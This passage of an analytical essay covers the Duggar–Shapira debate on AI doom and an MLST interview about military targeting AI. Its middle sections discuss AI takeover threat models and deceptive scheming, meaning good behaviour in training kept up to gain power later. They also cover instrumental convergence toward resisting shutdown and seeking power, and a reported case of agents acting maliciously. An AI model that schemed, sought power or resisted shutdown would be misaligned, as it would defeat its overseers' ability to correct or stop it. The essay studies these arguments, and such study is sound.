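In May 2026 he spent about eighty minutes challenging Brad Carson, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI policy group, in an episode titled "When AI Decides You're a Threat". Machine Learning Street Talk doesn't mention reasoning in its summary of the conversation. The show returned to mathematics on September 30, when it released an interview with Leo de Moura, the creator of Lean, about who checks a proof that no human can read. On October 26 it released an episode with Kevin Hartnett titled "Mathematics Just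 Changed Forever". The show doesn't identify the host of either mathematics episode in its episode list.

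## Duggar's P(doom) and the arguments for AI takeover

Duggar and Shapira turned to Duggar's P(doom) three minutes into their October 2024 debate and spent eleven minutes on it. Doom Debates said the number "might shock you" but didn't print it in the episode notes, and it doesn't seem to have appeared in writing anywhere else. The notes also don't give the time span, what Duggar counts as doom, or how he divides the risk among rogue AI, people misusing AI, and other causes such as nuclear war. The only written clue is the episode's title, where Shapira put a question mark and an exclamation mark after "high P(doom)".

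Someone can estimate a high total probability of catastrophe and still seriously doubt that AI will take over. Suppose they give a 2% chance that a rogue AI causes a catastrophe this century, a 10% chance that people cause one with AI's help, perhaps by designing a pandemic, and an 8% chance of a nuclear war unrelated to AI. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.92, or about 19%. Most people would call that high, but rogue AI accounts for only about a tenth of it. These numbers are made up, and Duggar's own may be very different.

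Like any P(doom), the total also depends on which outcomes count. A nuclear war could kill billions and still leave survivors, so someone who counts only extinction would leave out most of that risk. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects "we will permanently lose control of it". In that case, he added, "most people could die", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Some people would count the permanent loss of control as doom even if everyone survived.

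P(doom) estimates are also less precise than they look. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put his own at 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess", as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported. Inside an AI lab, a P(doom) of 10% can mean that someone is extremely uncertain about a technology with no precedent.

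Shapira divides his case for doom into two questions, whether AI can kill us and, if so, whether it will. Justin Helps, the science educator behind the YouTube channel Primer, told him that an AI coding tool was impressive but seemed "a long way from playing the universe like a video game". Helps put the chance that a capable enough AI would kill us at about 95%. If he thought there was a 10% chance of such an AI by 2040, he would give a P(doom) of 9.5% for that date, and a much higher one for 2100. Doubts about present neural networks, like Duggar's, affect only the answer to the first question.

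### The "doom train"

Shapira calls the argument for takeover the "doom train", and its premises are the stations where a skeptic can get off. There are roughly five:

1. AI will far exceed human ability.
2. That much intelligence is enough to take power from people.
3. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
4. Most final goals give an AI reasons to seek power (instrumental convergence).
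5. People won't solve alignment before such an AI arrives.

Moderate doubts about each premise add up. If each one has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.8^5, or 33%. At 60% each, it is 8%. Defenders of the argument reply that people choose probabilities that are too low when they go through a long list, because they forget to assume the earlier premises are true. For example, someone who is unsure whether intelligence brings power should be much surer after assuming an AI that beats every human at science, business and persuasion.

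Duggar and Shapira spent the last hour of the debate on these arguments. The notes list the topics and times but not what either man said, so they don't show where, if anywhere, Duggar stopped agreeing with the case for AI doom.

### Could AI take over?

They began with "the 100-year view" and spent almost ten minutes on it. A century-long horizon makes the first premise easier to defend. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while transistors switch billions of times a second, and a computer doesn't have to fit inside a skull. Engineers also have a hundred years to replace any design that fails. Duggar's claim that neural networks are weaker than Turing machines therefore does little to weaken this premise, since it is about transformers with a fixed window, and he probably accepts that people can extend them.

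The next topic was intelligence versus optimization power. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky defined optimization power as the ability to steer the world into a small set of preferred outcomes, and proposed measuring it in bits. Reaching the best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes takes 10 bits, because 2^10 = 1,024. He defined intelligence as optimization power relative to the resources used. Evolution has a lot of optimization power, since it produced eyes and wings, but it took hundreds of millions of years and involved no understanding.

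This distinction weakens one reply to the argument for takeover, because a system that reliably gets the outcomes it aims for is dangerous whether or not we call what it does reasoning. But a chess engine is very good at reaching checkmate, and it still can't stop its owner from turning off the computer. A takeover would require optimization across many areas at once, including the physical world and people's behavior.

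The two then discussed whether intelligence is enough to take over. People who think it is often point to chimpanzees, which are stronger than humans but survive only where humans let them. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because humans gained this power by working in large groups, with tools and knowledge that took many thousands of years to accumulate, rather than through any one person's intelligence. An AI could get around some of these requirements by copying itself and starting with everything people have written down.

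A related idea is that the universe is "hackable", meaning that nature contains exploits, like bugs in a program, that a sufficiently smart agent could find. Nuclear fission is a good example. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and less than seven years later a single bomb destroyed a city. Very few people in 1937 would have believed that a lump of metal could do that. But knowing the physics was not enough to build the bomb. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and much of the work was separating the right kind of uranium. An AI that found a comparable exploit would still need factories, or people willing to run them, and it would have to keep its plans secret in the meantime.

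MLST has also aired doubts about this premise from people other than Duggar. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Munk debate on AI commentary David Foster*, Scarfe and Foster complained that the physicist Max Tegmark hadn't given a credible mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. Their demand for a mechanism is partly fair. A weak chess player can be confident of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves the grandmaster will make. But the player knows the rules and has seen grandmasters win, whereas nobody has seen an AI take over a country.

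The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's AI systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios also noted that AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously in some cases, so some of these abilities may already exist in a weak form.

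### Building only narrow AI

The debate next turned to narrow systems, which people could build instead if general AI is dangerous. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, helps biologists without making plans or dealing with anyone. Thousands of such tools could provide many of the benefits of AI with much less risk of a takeover, though people could still misuse them.

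The main difficulty is that companies have strong reasons to build general agents. A customer who wants AI to run a business doesn't want to connect a thousand separate programs. By September 2026, AI companies had made what Axios called "breathtaking leaps in autonomy" and in AI's ability to speed up AI research. A policy of building only narrow AI is still possible, but companies are unlikely to limit themselves to it if left alone.

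Shapira (2026), in *Will AI actually destroy humanity*, disputed a similar hope at a conference in Berkeley. A participant suggested that dangerous AI wouldn't come soon because warnings like Shapira's would lead people to act sanely. Shapira answered, "I claim humanity is generally insane."

### Orthogonality

Duggar and Shapira debated the orthogonality thesis for nearly 24 minutes, longer than any other topic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a later essay that disputes the thesis, summarizes it as the claim that intelligence and final goals are axes along which "possible agents can freely vary". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The usual example of the thesis is an AI that wants only to make paperclips and is brilliant at it.

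The best argument for the thesis describes how to build such agents. Many chess programs look ahead through possible moves, score the positions they reach and choose the move that leads to the best score. A programmer who reverses the scoring gets a program that looks just as far ahead for ways to be checkmated. More generally, the part of a planner that predicts what will happen can work with any rule for ranking the results. A few goals are exceptions, such as the goal of being stupid, so careful versions of the thesis cover only "more or less any" goal.

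In this form, the thesis is about which minds are possible. It allows for superintelligent AIs that are kind as well as ones that make paperclips, but it doesn't imply how likely people are to build either.

Scott Aaronson rejects what he calls the "practical version" of the thesis. He argues that anyone who accepts it can no longer see education and knowledge as ways of making people morally better. The chess program doesn't refute his claim, which is about what usually happens. But education may improve people only because they already care a little about others, so that learning about someone's suffering moves them. A paperclip maker that learned the same facts would just get better at predicting what people do. How much Aaronson's point applies to AI therefore depends on whether training gives AI something like human concerns. It might, since language models learn from an enormous amount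 of human writing, but a model could learn to describe those concerns without having them.

A person can also reject orthogonality without thinking that intelligence makes anyone good. Shapira debated a pseudonymous guest, Lumpenspace, in another episode, and its chapter list describes orthogonality as their core disagreement. Yet Lumpenspace said no several times when Shapira asked the guest to agree that "the arc of intelligence bends toward morality".

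One way to hold that combination is to argue that great intelligence rules out stupid goals, whether or not it leads to kind ones. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that strange minds are possible but denies that the systems people actually build would become radically capable while keeping "completely stupid goals". On this view, the paperclip story assumes that an AI could think about its goal indefinitely and never drop it.

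Defenders of orthogonality would ask what standard the AI would use to drop the goal. If it cares only about paperclips, it will see that dropping the goal would lead to fewer of them, so it will keep the goal. This reply is strong for a planner with a separate scoring rule, like the chess program, but weaker for a neural network, where beliefs and values may be mixed together and learning more could change both. Nobody knows how cleanly a future AI would separate them.

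### From possible minds to trained ones

Much of the confusion about the orthogonality thesis comes from its name. In statistics, people ordinarily take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", as *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* points out. On that reading, the thesis would imply that aligned AI is extremely unlikely, which is a far stronger claim than that a paperclip-making AI is possible. The takeover argument needs a claim closer to the stronger one, because a possible AI is not a threat if no one will build it.

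Nora Belrose, who has been a guest on MLST, and Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, directly attacked the step from possible to likely in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They criticized an argument about scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to gain power later. According to this argument, only a few goals would make an AI behave well because it really wants what its developers want, while a huge number of other goals would make it behave well as a trick. Most of the AIs that do well in training would therefore be schemers, and training would probably produce one.

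Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never work. For example, a network that answers yes or no to 20-bit inputs has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible inputs. If a developer trains it on 1,000 of them, it could give either answer on the other 1,047,576, so 2^1,047,576 functions fit the training data perfectly. Nearly all of those functions do no better than guessing on the remaining inputs. If counting functions were a good way to predict what a network learns, the network should be useless on anything new. In practice, networks often generalize well, because training strongly favors some functions over others.

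This is a good objection to counting every possible goal equally, but it doesn't show that training favors good goals. If training favors simple functions, for example, a pessimist can still argue that "get high scores" or "gain influence" is simpler than "do what the developers want". Belrose and Pope thought people should put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, partly because they doubted that networks contain anything like a separate slot for a goal. That estimate seems too low for systems nobody had built yet.

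Their criticism also doesn't rule out other kinds of failure. An AI with no hidden plan could still do harm because its developers rewarded the wrong thing or because someone told it to.

### Instrumental convergence

If training does produce an AI with an unintended goal, instrumental convergence is the reason to expect trouble even when that goal sounds harmless. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips, cure a disease or prove theorems will usually do better with more money and computing power, and it will do worse if someone turns it off.

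Suppose an agent can turn left, where it shuts down, or right, where it can choose among three other outcomes. If its goal ranks the four outcomes at random, the top-ranked outcome is on the right three times out of four. With 99 outcomes on the right, that rises to 99% of the time. The agent usually turns right because most of the outcomes are there, even though survival is not itself one of its goals.

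Belrose and Pope's objection applies here too, since developers don't pick goals at random. A developer could train an agent to shut down when asked, and that agent would turn left. The size of the goal also matters. An AI that has to book one flight by noon gains very little from taking over an airline, and the attempt would probably make it miss the deadline. The argument is much stronger for an AI with open-ended goals that it pursues for years.

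### The rocket alignment analogy

The last subject before the closing remarks was Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue set in a world where people are building rockets but don't understand orbits. One character thinks engineers can get to the Moon by pointing the rocket at it and steering along the way. The other says that nobody yet knows where to point a rocket even in principle. She wants to start with the simpler question of how fast a cannonball would have to travel to circle the Earth forever. Yudkowsky was defending theoretical work on alignment that had no obvious connection to real AI systems.

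The analogy works best against people who think good intentions and quick fixes will be enough. It is less convincing as a description of how engineers learn, since real rocket builders blew up many rockets and fixed what went wrong, and the Apollo crews could correct their course on the way to the Moon. AI developers can also test a model, retrain it and inspect all its weights, which no one can do with a human brain. Belrose and Pope relied heavily on this point in an earlier essay, *AI is easy to control*, where they put the risk of takeover at about 1%.

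Yudkowsky's side reasonably answers that testing works only while people can still notice mistakes and undo them. A model that behaves well when it has no chance of taking power may behave differently once it has one, and people would not get a second attempt. The main disagreement is whether we can learn enough about stronger systems by testing weaker ones.

### The Brad Carson interview

There is better evidence about the harms that concern Duggar now, which don't depend on the arguments for AI takeover. MLST released his interview with Brad Carson on May 31, 2026. Carson, a former congressman, general counsel of the US Army and acting under secretary of defense, co-founded and runs the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

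According to Machine Learning Street Talk's *When AI Decides You're a Threat* (2026), Carson argued that "the genie is not out of the bottle" because people have held back dangerous technology before and the West still controls the chips that AI runs on. According to the notes, he cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, which they describe as halting research on recombinant DNA. In fact, scientists had agreed to pause some experiments in 1974, and at Asilomar they worked out safety rules under which most of the research could resume. The example still supports Carson's case, but it involved a small group of specialists and a short pause, not an industry worth trillions of dollars.

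According to the notes, Duggar then took the conversation "somewhere darker". In the scenario they describe, a heat map made by Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armed forces, gives a person a score of 0.73 for being a combatant, and the military then attacks. The military has accepted in advance that the model will sometimes be wrong, and no one takes responsibility for the errors. Even researchers who study the insides of neural networks can't say why the model picked that person. The wording is the show's, and the notes don't quote either man on the subject or include Carson's reply.

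The example is plausible. An author interviewed by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, called Palantir's Maven Smart System almost "the operating system of war today" and said every US combatant command has it. That doesn't mean Maven gives people scores like the one in the scenario.

If such a score is accurate on average, about 270 of every 1,000 people who score 0.73 are not combatants, and there is no way to know from the score which ones. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't define how much doubt is too much. An army that uses a cutoff of 0.7 has set that limit itself, perhaps without anyone deciding that it was acceptable.

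The claim that nobody would be accountable is less certain. The notes include the line "You cannot court-martial a model," but a court can try the officer who ordered the strike. However, an officer who relies on an opaque model has a better excuse than one who relies on an informant. The officer can ask how the informant knows, and a court can later ask whether the officer checked. With a neural network there may be no explanation that anyone can read, so an officer could claim to have relied reasonably on an approved system.

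None of this requires superintelligence or an AI with its own goals. It also falls well short of extinction, so it is unclear from the interview how much of Duggar's P(doom), if any, comes from military AI.

According to the notes, the hosts learned after recording that Carson's organization "is backed by EA-aligned philanthropy (not sponsored)". EA stands for effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded much of the research and advocacy on extinction risk from AI. The funding is a reason to check Carson's claims about regulation carefully, but it has little bearing on the targeting problem, which, according to the same notes, Duggar raised himself.
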